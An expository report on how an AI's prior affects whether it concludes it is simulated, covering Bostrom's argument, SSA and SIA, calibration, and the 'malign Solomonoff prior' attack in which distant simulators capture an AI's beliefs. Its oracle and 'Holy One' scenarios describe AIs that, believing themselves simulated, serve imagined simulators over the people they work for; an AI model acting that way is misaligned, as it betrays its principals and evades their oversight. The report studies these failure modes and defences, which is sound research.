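# Setting an AI's prior so that it does not conclude it is simulated

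## Priors, simulated worlds and what it means to be calibrated

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that an agent's observations come from a computation on someone else's machine, rather than from base reality, the physical world that nobody is simulating. Philosophers have mostly asked whether people are simulated, but the question applies at least as directly to an AI, because an AI is already a program, and anyone with a copy of it and enough hardware can run it in an environment they designed. An AI that concluded it was probably simulated might start to take whoever runs the simulation into account when it predicts or acts, and a powerful outsider could run copies of it to bring this about. Several researchers have therefore proposed fixing the AI's starting assumptions so that it never gives the simulation hypothesis much weight.

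Those starting assumptions are the AI's prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has observed anything. Its observations are its evidence, and the probabilities it ends up with are its posterior. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose one bag holds only red marbles, another holds half red and half blue, and a coin toss decides which bag a marble is drawn from. Each bag has a prior of 0.5. If the marble is red, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the all-red bag and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the mixed one, so the posterior for the all-red bag is two thirds.

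If both bags contain only red marbles, the probability stays at 0.5 however many are drawn, because every draw is equally likely under both hypotheses. Similarly, if a simulation is good enough that an AI would observe the same things in it as in base reality, further observation won't help the AI tell which it is in, and its conclusion will depend heavily on its prior probabilities.

### Bostrom's argument

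The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known argument for taking the hypothesis seriously in 2003. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, takes it apart step by step. Bostrom assumes that a simulated mind can be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of "ancestor simulations", which replay the civilisation's own early history. He puts the cost of simulating all of human history at 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and the speed of a computer with the mass of a planet at roughly 10^42 operations a second. Even at the top of that range, one such machine could get through a million human histories every second. (The estimate relies on shortcuts. Distant stars and the inside of the Earth need only be good enough that nobody notices.)

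Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, f_i the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is then

f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N) / (f_p × f_i × N + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred matures, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs ten million, then f_sim, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated, is about 0.999. Because each interested civilisation could run so many simulations, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisation reaches maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs such simulations, or almost everyone with human-type experiences is simulated.

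The formula assumes that civilisations which run simulations had early populations of about the same size as those which don't, a flaw Bostrom later acknowledged with Marcin Kulczycki. In Carlsmith's counterexample, a civilisation of ten people runs a thousand simulations of ten people each, while a civilisation of a billion people runs none. The formula puts the simulated fraction of people at 500/501, but the true fraction is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and Kulczycki discuss fixes, though for most purposes exactly how f_sim is calculated matters less than what an agent should do with it.

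That last step depends on what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information suggesting that your own experiences are more or less likely than theirs to be simulated, then your simulation credence (the probability you give to being simulated) should be x. The overall conclusion is still only that at least one of the three possibilities is true. In his original paper, Bostrom suggested spreading one's credence about evenly over the three, and in 2008 he put the probability of being simulated at around 20%.

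The principle depends heavily on its proviso about information. *Are You a Sim?*, a critique of the principle, objects that an agent with particular information about whether it belongs to some group should base its credence on that information rather than on the general proportion of agents in the group. This objection is strongest when simulated and real observers can see some difference between their situations. The principle is much harder to resist when their experiences are indistinguishable, and Carlsmith reads even sceptics of the simulation argument, such as Jonathan Birch and Ben Garfinkel, as sympathetic to it in that case.

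### One real AI and 999 simulated ones

Indifference divides probability among the agents inside a single world. An AI that is unsure which world exists also needs an anthropic rule to compare worlds containing different numbers of agents like itself. The two main candidates in the literature can be stated using n, the number of agents in a world who share one's evidence, and r, the number in one's "reference class", the wider set of observers one supposedly might have been.

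Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a world's posterior is proportional to its prior × n, where n is the number of agents in that world who share one's evidence. SIA therefore favours worlds with many such agents. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the posterior is proportional to the prior × n/r, where r is the size of the world's reference class, so SSA favours worlds where such agents make up a large share of that class. Both rules then split each world's probability equally among the agents who share the evidence.

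In this example, possible world A has a prior of 0.9 and contains one real AI. Possible world B has a prior of 0.1 and contains one real AI and 999 simulated ones. The AIs in both worlds all have the same observations. If the reference class is the AIs with those observations, n/r is 1 in both worlds, so SSA leaves the priors unchanged and divides B's 0.1 equally among its 1,000 AIs. SIA multiplies B's weight by 1,000 before dividing it.

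| Where the AI might be | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| World A, real | 0.9000 | 0.0089 |
| World B, real | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| World B, simulated | 0.0999 | 0.9901 |

So the simulation credence is about 0.10 under SSA and about 0.99 under SIA, from the same prior and the same evidence.

To keep that credence below 0.01 under SSA, it is enough to cut B's prior from 0.1 to 0.01. Under SIA, the prior has to fall below about 0.00001, a ten-thousandfold cut. The SIA threshold also falls as the number of copies rises. With a million simulated AIs in B instead of 999, it is about one in a hundred million, so a low prior chosen for one number of copies gives no protection against someone who can run more.

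SSA's lower figure of 0.10 depends heavily on how narrowly the example draws the reference class. Suppose the class also includes a million human bystanders in each world. The AIs that share the evidence are then about one in a million of the class in world A and one in 1,001 in world B, and SSA gives a simulation credence of 0.99, the same as SIA to two decimal places. Suppose instead that the only added members are a billion citizens of the advanced civilisation running the simulations, who exist only in B. Then very few members of the class in B share the AI's evidence, and SSA gives a simulation credence of about one in ten million. Carlsmith complains that nobody has explained what fixes the right class, and in this example SSA can give almost any answer depending on which class is chosen.

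SSA can't always use the narrow class either. Carlsmith shows this with a coin toss. God creates ten people whichever way the coin lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue, and on tails, all ten get red. If you find yourself in red, tails is clearly more likely, and both rules normally put heads at 1/11. But if the reference class contains only people who share your evidence, everyone in it wears red whichever way the coin lands, so seeing your jacket leaves the probability of heads at one half.

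SIA also has implausible consequences. If God creates one person on heads and a million on tails, all in identical rooms, a person following SIA who wakes in such a room should put heads at about one in a million, even though the coin was fair and nothing else has happened. In cosmology, the same reasoning lets a philosopher overrule physicists without doing any experiments, simply by preferring the theory with more observers. Carlsmith still favours SIA because he thinks SSA's problems are worse, but he concedes that SIA seems to lead to certainty that the world is infinite and then gives little guidance about which infinite world it is. Since nobody has a rule without serious problems, a designer who wants a low simulation credence can't count on the AI using whichever rule makes that easiest to achieve.

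### Arguing from the standard picture, and arguing from the prior

Carlsmith distinguishes two types of simulation argument. In the first, which he calls Type 1, we treat our standard picture of the world, including its claims about physics, brains and computing power, as very likely true. We then infer that many simulations will exist unless something stops civilisations from making them, and conclude that we may well be in one. He reads Bostrom's paper as a Type 1 argument.

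One problem with the simulation argument is selective scepticism. To conclude that we are simulated, one has to accept our evidence about what a planet-sized computer could do but reject our evidence that the stars are real, because the simulations Bostrom has in mind save computation by faking the stars. The evidence about the stars is at least as good, and it comes from the same sciences. Someone who accepted both would conclude that the simulated people are somebody else.

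The argument also tends to undermine itself. If we are simulated, we have only studied simulated computers, while the argument depends on computers at a level of reality we have never seen. Yet it leaves us almost certain about them. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who assigns 0.99 to the computing claims, a one-third chance to being simulated if they are true, and the remaining 0.01 to being simulated in some other way. If that person supposes they are simulated, they must still assign a probability of 33/34 to the claims being true in the simulators' world. Carlsmith grants that these objections "aren't necessarily fatal" and sketches possible replies, but he advises against relying on the computing claims at all.

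A Type 2 argument relies on the prior instead. Suppose that most observers of some kind are simulated, and that you are an observer of that kind. Unless the rest of your evidence is more likely to turn up in a real observer's life than in a simulated one's, your credence that you are simulated should, on that supposition, stay as high as the proportion of these observers who are simulated. You can therefore give very little probability to being a real observer in a world where nearly all observers of your kind are simulated. If there are 999,999 simulated observers for each real one, you can give it at most one in a million. In world B, the real AI gets a thousandth of B's probability.

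The same reasoning applies to observers whose experiences differ. Carlsmith imagines a scientist who is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated copies of her present experience. He thinks she should feel uneasy about whether she is the original. Suppose the scanner is slightly faulty, so the copies see different random specks of light. She could reason that, according to her picture of the world, no simulated person sees the specks she sees, so she must be real. This seems absurd, because before she had any evidence, these specks were no more likely to belong to the original than to a copy. Her picture is only one of about a billion equally plausible ones, and in all the others the specks belong to a simulated person.

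He is inclined to extend this reasoning even to a case where a human hears the government announce that it will only ever simulate squid. A prior that is even-handed between species should give similar weight to worlds in which some other species simulates humans who hear false announcements about squid. He admits that this is counterintuitive and that he doesn't know how far the reasoning holds.

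The constraint does not settle how much credence B should get. Teruji Thomas, another philosopher, has argued that we are almost certainly simulated, because even if we are real, the expected number of simulated people per real person is huge. In the example, this amounts to treating 0.9 and 0.1 as the AI's credences conditional on being real. Holding that ratio fixed and adding 999 simulated AIs for each real one in B gives weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 99.9, and a simulation credence of 0.99, as under SIA. Carlsmith replies that we need not hold the ratio fixed and can instead keep B's total at 0.1 and redistribute it within B, which gives the SSA figure of 0.10.

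A third way to respect the constraint is to lower the probability of B itself to almost zero, as a designer does in setting an AI's prior against simulated worlds. Carlsmith considers the equivalent move for people and thinks it seems dogmatic, like the scientist deciding that her button must be about to malfunction because otherwise she would probably be a copy. I think this criticism is fair when someone already had empirical grounds for B and drops them to escape the conclusion. It is weaker when a general principle for choosing priors, adopted for other reasons, happens to give B a low probability.

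The most studied principle of that sort is the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Fix a universal computer, one that can run any program, and give each program a weight of two to the minus its length in bits. The prior probability of a string of observations x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

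Short programs dominate the sum, so an agent with this prior expects its observations to have a simple source.

### Calibration and the logarithmic score

We need a standard to judge whether an AI's credence that it is simulated is too high or too low. One such standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. When a calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 70% to many claims, about 70% of them turn out true. Calibration isn't enough on its own, though. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated but nearly useless.

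The logarithmic score also rewards informative forecasts. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score lower. With natural logarithms, giving the truth a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 and giving it 0.01 scores −4.61. Giving it zero scores minus infinity, which no later success can make up for. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what it believes.

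Both standards require an average over cases, and with copies around it matters what counts as a case. Imagine drawing a world a thousand times with the example's probabilities. About 900 draws give world A and about 100 give world B. Altogether they contain 1,000 real AIs and 99,900 simulated ones. Pool all the agents and 99% of them are simulated, so an AI that says 0.99 is calibrated. Average within each world first, so that every world counts once however crowded it is, and the simulated share is 0 in the A worlds and 0.999 in the B worlds, about 0.10 overall. By that reckoning the calibrated answer is 0.10. The logarithmic score splits in the same way:

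| Stated simulation credence | Average score over agents | Average score over worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.28 | −0.32 |
| 0.99 | −0.06 | −4.15 |

Which of the two answers does much better depends on the average, even though the two AIs agree on how often each world occurs and who lives in it.

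## How a distant simulator could steer an AI through its beliefs

The example of worlds A and B assumed that B contained 999 simulated AIs, but in practice somebody has to decide whether to run simulated AIs, and how many. If an AI's simulation credence rises with the number of copies, anyone with enough hardware can raise it on purpose. The AI may then start trying to please whoever it thinks is running the simulation, which is called anthropic capture. A distant simulator is a powerful agent elsewhere that runs copies of an AI to influence the original.

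The number of copies needed depends on the anthropic rule. If B keeps its prior of 0.1, ten copies are enough under SIA to raise its credence that it is simulated to one half. Under SSA with the narrow reference class, no number of copies can raise it above 0.1.

### Hacking the most probable environment

Some designs for a safe AI base its goals on the causes of its inputs as well as the inputs themselves. For example, an AI built to do what its programmers mean receives keystrokes, infers that programmers typed them, builds a model of those programmers, and tries to do what the people in that model meant. This lets it cope with typing errors and badly worded instructions, but makes everything it does depend on who it believes is typing.

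A distant simulator can attack that belief by running many copies of the AI, or many AIs so similar that none can tell by introspection whether it is the original. They all receive the same keystrokes. With enough copies, the AI's most probable explanation for a keystroke is that the simulator's machine produced it. The simulator also decides what else is true inside the simulation, including who the "programmers" are and what they want. So the AI in base reality keeps doing what it thinks its programmers want, but it is wrong about who they are. This attack is called probable environment hacking. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, noticed it as a security problem, and Rolf Nelson had earlier suggested a less general version.

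The AI does the harm itself, because of what it believes about the simulator. The simulator never sends the AI anything, and might be too far away for a signal to reach it. An AI that never thought about distant simulators would behave the same no matter how many copies of it they ran.

Running the copies has no physical effect on the original AI, so it is puzzling why a simulator would bother. The usual answer relies on logical decision theories. An agent following one of these theories chooses as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning happens, including inside another agent's accurate model of it. A simulator that reasons this way has a reason to run the copies, because an AI with a good model of the simulator will expect copies only if the simulator is the sort of agent that runs them. The AI can work this out too, so it expects many copies of itself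 to exist and raises its credence that it is simulated.

If the AI goes on to control its whole future light cone (the region of space and time that anything starting from here could ever reach), a simulator that captured the AI would have a say over all of it. Running the simulations would take only a tiny fraction of the resources in that region. The simulator would do even better if the AI expected the copies but the simulator never had to run them.

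The attack should work by default when three conditions hold:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its inputs using naturalised induction, which means treating itself as a physical part of the world, or some similar method.
2. It thinks distant superintelligences are likely to use logical decision theories and to care what happens in our future light cone.
3. Its goals are set up so that a change in its beliefs about its environment can redirect them.

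Designers could try to remove the second condition by keeping the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences. This seems sensible for any AI that isn't fully autonomous, especially since such thinking creates other security problems besides probable environment hacking. They could also weaken the third condition by making sure that the AI's beliefs about its environment are never enough on their own to cause a catastrophe. For example, a safeguard could depend directly on a switch that the programmers press. A distant simulator can't control what the AI believes about that switch, because the programmers can press it and the AI senses the press directly. An alarm that goes off when the AI starts to imagine superintelligences planning to hack it would also help.

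Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains Christiano's argument that the Solomonoff prior gives outside agents a way to influence predictions. In a review of it, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, warns against defences that assume an AI will be too weak to work out what simulators would do. Even if today's system is too weak, a more capable successor may not be. A commenter suggested making the AI averse to rethinking its whole picture of the world on anthropic grounds. Kosoy could imagine training an AI this way but didn't think it would be simple.

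### An oracle and a war

An AI doesn't need goals of its own to be open to this attack. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a superintelligent oracle that only makes honest predictions about what people will observe. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation. The humans ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

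By any ordinary calculation the humans would win the war, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust, so the oracle should predict more approval after a war. But it considers how little computation it would take to simulate an oracle answering an important question. The simulation needs to contain only the oracle and its observations, and a civilisation interested in such moments could run millions of simulations for each real moment. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

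The oracle then considers why anyone would run such simulations. One natural reason is to make oracles in base reality go through this reasoning, and so influence the civilisations that trust them. The oracle surveys the kinds of civilisation likely to exist and finds that human values are rather unusual, while values like the aliens' are more common. The simulators therefore probably favour the aliens. If so, they will show the oracle a disapproving president when it recommends war and an approving one when it recommends giving in. The oracle therefore answers that giving in is more likely to win the president's approval. This is its honest best prediction of what it will observe, made without any sympathy for the aliens.

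Some invented numbers show how little it takes to reverse the answer. Say that in base reality the president would approve with probability 0.9 after a war and 0.3 after giving in, and that every simulator favours the aliens in the way described. Then, for a simulation credence of s, the probabilities of approval are

- after war: 0.9 × (1 − s)
- after giving in: 0.3 × (1 − s) + s.

The oracle predicts equal approval after giving in and after a war when s is 0.375. Above that, it recommends giving in. When s is 0.99, it predicts approval of 0.993 after giving in and 0.009 after a war.

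Several commenters on Matolcsi's post objected that the oracle can't know what the simulators want. Civilisations with almost any values would find it useful to influence oracles, so running simulations reveals very little about a civilisation's values. One commenter pointed out that the simulators might even be humans who had won the war and were trying to counter the aliens' influence. Matolcsi agrees that inferring the simulators' values is speculative, but replies that a superintelligence with a lot of computing power could probably learn something about how those values are distributed, and that any information at all is enough.

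Whether a little information is enough depends on s. Suppose the simulators who favour humans reward war in the same way. If s is 0.99, the oracle recommends giving in once it thinks that 51% of the simulations favour the aliens. If s is 0.5, it has to think that more than 80% do. A designer who can't eliminate the simulation hypothesis could therefore still benefit from making it less probable, because the oracle would have to believe that the simulators' preferences were much more lopsided before it changed its answer.

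Matolcsi also thinks that all the simulators, whatever their other values, would want us to hand power to an AI that works out the range of values simulators have and then serves those values. So an oracle could have a reason to recommend this even if it had no idea which side the simulators take in the war.

Another objection is that anyone could sway such an agent by promising it unlimited rewards or threatening it with unlimited punishments outside the simulation, so developers would presumably train the weakness out well before an AI became superhuman. Matolcsi agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce his oracle. He treats it mostly as a thought experiment and doubts that the argument matters much in the near term.

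### Why the oracle and the farmer disagree

After the humans in the story give in, a poor farmer in the surrendered territory asks the oracle why anyone who only wanted to influence oracles would simulate his life in such detail. He thinks he is more likely to be in base reality, or in a full simulation of the world that somebody made for another reason. The oracle replies that this would be a good argument if he existed outside the one sentence it has just heard.

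The farmer and the oracle might agree completely about which civilisations exist and what they simulate, but still reach different conclusions, because the simulators have made millions of copies of the oracle and few or none of the farmer. Kosoy makes the same point about an AI and its user in her review of Xu. Both may be targets, but an attacker has much more reason to simulate the powerful one. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, she describes this as a failure of the usual expectation that rational agents who share their evidence will agree. She conjectures, but has not proved, that agents would agree under her framework, which gives no special status to any agent's point of view.

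The oracle's reasons for thinking it is simulated don't carry over to the farmer, who loses his home because of a belief he has no grounds to share. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, says he used to largely believe that if an AI has good reasons to think it is simulated, its makers should think so too. He thought a belief formed by sound reasoning was not an attack, until conversations with Kosoy and others partly changed his mind.

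Making the two agree wouldn't remove the danger. If the designers force the oracle to assume that the humans exist whenever it does, simulators can get around this by simulating everybody on Earth. That takes more resources, but still few compared with the stakes if the decision will shape the future of a whole universe, and a civilisation may make many such decisions before it has spread beyond a few stars. Matolcsi thinks the humans' bigger mistake was to ask for probabilities without considering how much more their decision matters in base reality.

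This argument does not require the Solomonoff prior, although most earlier versions used it. The oracle only needs to make reasonable guesses about how many copies of itself exist. A weighting like the Solomonoff prior becomes useful if the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and it makes no sense to ask which are more numerous. The simulators might then need to run only one simulation, as long as it is in a part of their universe that takes few bits to describe.

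Kosoy also thinks the problem extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. In her review, the attack requires an AI that prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough to work out what sorts of civilisation exist and what they would simulate, and frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own actions and observations. She calls an AI with this last property "cartesian". Since any powerful AI needs some preference for simple explanations, she expects the attack to apply to neural networks as well.

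### When the AI is still learning what to value

A common reply is that an AI can believe it is probably simulated and still act as if it were not, because its choices matter much more in base reality. This works only if the AI already knows what it values, since otherwise it can't tell which situations matter more. In many designs, the AI has to learn its values from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, it infers what somebody wants from how they behave.

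Suppose a distant superintelligence called Mu runs simulations of such an AI, which is trying to learn its teacher's values. In each simulation, the teacher is a "muman", who shares Mu's values but pretends to be human. If the AI gives a 99% probability to being in one of Mu's simulations, it must also give 99% to its teacher being a muman, and so to Mu's values being the ones it should adopt. Watching the teacher for longer doesn't help, because a perfect imitation behaves exactly like a human.

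The obvious objection is that Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. If every copy acts as though it were in base reality, the simulated copies will learn the wrong values, but the real one will watch a real human and learn the right ones. Mu can influence the real AI only if that AI considers that it might be in one of Mu's simulations. This is a good answer if the AI can act this way. To do so, it has to disregard the simulation hypotheses while it learns, and nobody has a clear way to specify precisely which hypotheses those are.

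Kosoy's review of Xu includes a story in which an AI's goal is misdirected in much the same way. You wake up with no memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards who call you the Holy One and beg you to save their world. The summoning spell has given you a strong desire to help whoever summoned you. You soon understand the wizards' world far better than they do, but you can't explain why you are the Holy One rather than a milkmaid. Then you realise that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate a world like this from the Holy One's point of view. You conclude that one of them must be your real summoner, and you start giving it what it wants.

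Someone replying to the review doubted that a mind with more human motives would go along with this. A person in the Holy One's position would want to help the head wizard, help their summoner and save the world, and the same actions would usually serve all three. When these motives conflicted, the weeping man in front of that person would probably matter more than a conclusion about other universes. An AI could have the same mixture of motives, and it could stop and ask its supervisors whenever those motives conflicted.

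Kosoy answered that an AI which stopped for every tiny conflict would always be stopping. If designers let it ignore small conflicts, the wizards' side would look small enough to ignore, because for a cartesian AI the simulation hypothesis is astronomically more probable than the truth. This assumes that the AI becomes nearly certain it is simulated. The other person found it hard to imagine giving any anthropic argument more than 95% credence, if only because the whole way of thinking might be mistaken. Kosoy suspects that a developed theory of which civilisations exist would be more convincing than that, for instance if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

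### Could a simulator guess the right AI?

A distant simulator has never seen the AI it wants to influence, so it has to guess the AI's code, its planet and the history of the people who built it. Most of these guesses will be wrong, which makes convincing copies harder to produce than this report has assumed so far.

The entropy of the simulators' guesses, a measure in bits of how spread out they are, shows the size of this problem. If the guesses are spread evenly over 2^N possibilities, their entropy is N bits and each guess has a 2^(−N) chance of matching a particular AI. Sceptics conclude that an AI that gives a probability of p to being in base reality should give only about p × 2^(−N) to being in any one simulation. If N is 100, simulators would need to run about 10^30 simulations for the total probability of being in a simulation to equal p.

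Defenders of the argument reply that the AI doesn't know which situations arise naturally either. It learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes and that one maker has a particular name. Each of these facts would have been as hard to predict in base reality as in a simulation, so the factor of 2^(−N) applies to both hypotheses and cancels.

They give an example using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches. Suppose people keep control of their AI in half of the branches and lose it in the other half, and that each civilisation that keeps control later runs two simulations of an AI taking over. There are then two simulated takeovers for each real one. An AI that is taking over and knows only these facts should put its chance of being simulated at two thirds. Nothing it later learns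 about its planet changes that figure.

In this example, human simulators want to persuade a hostile AI in another branch to spare the people there. The same calculation would apply to simulators who wished us harm.

Sceptics answer with an analogy to a gas that started out compressed in one corner of a chamber and has since spread out. It is easy to produce an arrangement of particles that looks right for the gas today, but much harder to produce one that would end up back in the corner if the physics ran backwards. Similarly, simulators can easily invent plausible planets with plausible AIs on them, but only a tiny proportion of these could have developed from the Big Bang. To raise that proportion, the simulators might have to start their simulation from the Big Bang.

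The two sides are partly answering different questions, as a small example shows. Suppose that only eight situations arise naturally, all equally often. The simulators can't tell which of 1,024 plausible-looking situations these are, so they spread their simulations evenly over all 1,024. They run twice as many simulations as there are real AIs. Each of the eight natural situations then has 64 real AIs for every simulated one.

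An AI that can recognise its situation as one of the eight should therefore put its chance of being simulated at 1/65, or about 0.015. If it can't tell the natural situations from the merely plausible ones, it has to treat all 1,024 alike and put the chance at two thirds. If the simulators could narrow their guesses to the right eight, it should put the chance at two thirds whether or not it could recognise them.

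At most seven of the 10 bits of entropy in the simulators' guesses count against them. The other three reflect real variety among AIs and cancel, as the defenders say. The seven come from the simulators' ignorance, and they help an AI only if it knows more than the simulators do about which situations arise naturally. Defenders think this is unlikely for a young AI facing a superintelligence backed by an old civilisation.

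Sceptics reply that the AI doesn't need to check its history in detail. It sees what looks like an orderly past, and the simplest explanation is that the past really was orderly, because an imitation would be more complicated to explain. One sceptic admits that this inference feels like a hack, because nobody has a good theory of how a mind far smaller than the universe should reason about hypotheses it can't compute.

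The guessing problem is also much smaller if the simulator is less distant. A misaligned superintelligence that had taken over Earth in another branch of history would have detailed records of our world, perhaps including brain scans. It would spread its simulations over far fewer wrong guesses than an alien civilisation working from general principles.

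## Whether the Solomonoff prior already favours simulated worlds

The Solomonoff prior, the standard formal choice, gives a program less weight the longer it is. Christiano argued in 2016 that when an AI uses this prior to make an important decision, most of the weight may belong to programs that contain simulators. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that simulation hypotheses must get very little weight on the grounds that their programs have to describe the simulators as well as everything our own world needs.

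Much of the debate since then has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum. *Malign Prior Arguments*, the forum's index to the subject, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. A prior is "malign" in this sense if it gives weight to agents who want to mislead whoever uses it. The arguments are mostly informal and depend heavily on the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

### How a detour can make a program shorter

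Xu explains the idea in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* using a made-up version of the programming language Python in which every letter must be typed ten times, except inside quotation marks. Most programs written directly would be nearly ten times their normal length. But Python's exec command runs any quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the made-up language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, this method would bypass them.

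Christiano thinks that the shortest program for an AI's observations might take a similar detour through another universe. Suppose an AI uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a camera will record next. The argument goes like this:

1. Short programs can contain whole universes. The Solomonoff prior has no penalty for running time, so a program can start a universe from simple initial conditions and run it for billions of years. This can take less code than describing the Earth directly, because the Earth is complicated and the beginning of the universe was simple.
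2. Some of these universes contain agents. If life evolves in one and spreads, its descendants may eventually control most of what happens there.
3. The agents can influence the prior. Many short programs run the agents' universe and read a string of bits from some part of it. Agents who understand their own physics can work out which parts these are likely to be, and arrange what is in them.
4. The agents have a reason to do this. In other universes, people may be using the Solomonoff prior to make decisions that the agents care about. The agents can simulate those universes, see what the people there have observed, and write out the same observations.
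5. The output matches the camera's data until a decision matters. The agents then write whatever continuation would lead to the decision they want.

We could do the third step ourselves in a small way. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon could choose that program's output. The program is too long to have much weight, but agents with a complete theory of their physics could look for shorter ones.

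A program that predicts correctly for years and then misleads us need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because its code doesn't have to specify when to switch. The code contains only the rules of the agents' universe and a rule for reading the output. The agents decide when to switch, and their decision follows from the rules of their universe.

Each of these programs is a simulation hypothesis, because in each one the camera's data comes from the agents' machines. If these programs have most of the weight, the AI will assign a high probability to being simulated. It will do so without using SSA or SIA, since the prior already weights the possible sources of its observations.

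### Counting the bits

To compare the two kinds of program with invented numbers, suppose a direct program needs 200 bits for our physics and 200 more for the camera's position, or 400 in total. With a simulation program, the simulators also have to pick out our universe and this camera from everything else they might copy, and the less likely that choice is, the lower the program's weight. If they choose our camera with a probability of one in 1,024, for example, the effect is the same as adding ten bits to the program.

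If the simulators were no more likely than a random program to pick the camera, specifying it would take the same 400 bits. Describing the simulators and the place where they write their output might take another 20. At 420 bits, the program that goes through the simulators would have about a millionth of the direct program's weight.

But the simulators want to influence important decisions, so they can ignore everyone who isn't making one. They can also concentrate on people whose version of the prior favours the simulators' universe. (There are many versions because program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, and how simple a universe is can vary between them.) Ignoring everything else makes each remaining target more probable, which saves bits. Christiano calls this saving the anthropic update.

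Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. With the smaller fraction, each remaining target becomes 10^12 times more probable, which saves about 40 bits:

| Cost in bits (invented except for the saving) | Direct program | Through simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the simulators and their output | 0 | 20 |
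| Picking out our universe and the camera | 400 | 400 |
| Anthropic update | 0 | −40 |
| Total | 400 | 380 |

A 20-bit difference gives odds of 2^20, or about a million, to one that the camera's data comes from simulators. If one universe in a million uses a suitable version, the saving is only 30 bits and the odds fall to about a thousand to one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that describing the simulators takes 20 bits. Xu guesses that a universe containing intelligent agents, together with a rule for reading its output, takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. Xu considers this small because a program that reproduces everything leading up to an important decision probably needs at least a million bytes. But both routes must reproduce the same observations, so the odds depend on the difference between their lengths. With 80 bits for the simulators and a saving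 of 40, the simulators' route takes 440 bits, and the direct program is about a trillion times more probable.

The saving could also be much larger than 40 bits. Xu's two guesses leave out the places where nobody is predicting anything, such as the insides of stars, and simulators would ignore these too. If only one place in 2^100 contains somebody making predictions, ignoring the rest saves another 100 bits and puts the simulators ahead again, by 60 bits.

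One sceptic tried to estimate the simulators' costs separately and arrived at 96 bits in total:

- 18 bits for a universe that produces agents
- 18 for the agents to appear before the program begins its output
- 40 for them to guess how to control that output
- 15 for them to decide to copy data from important decisions
- 5 for them to decide to mislead us.

These are very rough guesses. The sceptic thought an hour's reflection could easily move the estimate of 40 to anywhere between 18 and 150. The last two items together imply that about one civilisation in a million would attempt this, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. The sceptic also thinks a prior with the anthropic update written into it would be simpler than one that relies on simulators to make the update.

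### Could the simulators control the output?

The 40 bits for guessing how to control the output reflect a more basic disagreement. In one standard version of the Solomonoff prior, a program has a working memory, where the agents live, and a separate output. The program writes to the output, but nothing in the working memory depends on what it writes there, so the agents can never observe the output. For every program that writes a 1 when the machine is in a certain state, another of the same length writes a 0.

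The sceptic concludes that the agents can't do better than the true prior over output rules, however intelligent they are. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and the agents' observations would be the same under all of them, any guess has a one in 1,024 chance of being right. The agents might build a beacon in a part of their universe that looks special to them, but this gives them no evidence that the program reads its output from there.

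Christiano accepts that the agents can't beat the true prior, but he doesn't think they need to. The direct program also needs an output rule, and that rule must read the bits recorded by one particular camera. The camera's builders weren't trying to make it easy for a short program to read. So the important comparison is between the probability that a rule reads this camera and the probability that it reads something the agents can control.

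Christiano illustrates this with arbitrary numbers. Suppose a fraction 2^(−1000) of output rules read the camera, while 2^(−600) read data from the highest-energy events in the universe. Agents who can control those events then have an advantage of 400 bits. They could also write the same data in many other places, such as the arrangement of huge clumps of matter or the region where their universe began. The camera has some advantages too, because it exists earlier in history and in a world where less is going on, but Christiano thinks these are minor.

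Wrong guesses don't hurt the agents much either. Suppose they encode 1s and 0s as photons of two frequencies, and the program reads them the other way round. Every bit of its output is then flipped relative to the camera's data, so it fails to match from the first bit and the AI discards the program. Only the programs for which the agents guessed correctly are left to influence the AI.

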